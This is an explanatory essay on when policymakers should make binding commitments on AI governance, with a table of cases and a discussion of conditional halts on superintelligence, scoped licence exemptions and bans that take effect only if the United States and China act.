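If a policymaker won't learn anything in time by waiting, or couldn't act afterwards, she should decide now. That doesn't mean she should make the decision hard to change, because useful evidence might still turn up. She has a reason to bind herself and her successors only if other people need to rely on the decision, or if a single lapse could be disastrous.

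| Decision | Will waiting help? | Could she act afterwards? | Who relies on her? | Sensible commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding for doctoral students | Not for those who have started | Yes | Current students | Guarantee their funding until they finish |
| Unsupervised AI in paint laboratories | Yes, if some laboratories use it | Yes | Laboratories that buy equipment | Licences for a fixed term |
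| Unsupervised AI in virus research | Perhaps, through controlled studies | Not after a dangerous virus escapes | Neighbouring countries | A ban for dangerous viruses until independent tests show the systems are safe |
| A halt to superintelligence | Disputed | Not if Yudkowsky and Soares are right | Every other country in the treaty | A treaty that ends when members agree that set conditions are met |

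Setting a fixed end date for a halt can backfire. If a halt ended after five years regardless of what happened, companies could keep their teams together, collect chips and start again from a stronger position. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer to end it when certain conditions are met. Someone then has to judge whether they have been met, and the treaty should name a body that gains nothing from either answer.

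Limiting the scope of a commitment is often safer. A minister could promise start-ups that for ten years they won't need a licence for models no more capable than those already public. The start-ups could plan around that promise, and the minister could still restrict a model with a new and dangerous ability.

A national leader can't halt the development of superintelligence by herself, but she could pass a law that bans the largest training runs once the United States and China both ban them. The law would place little burden on her country until then, and other governments would know in advance how it would act. If either the United States or China refused, she would still have to rely on whatever precautions she could take at home.
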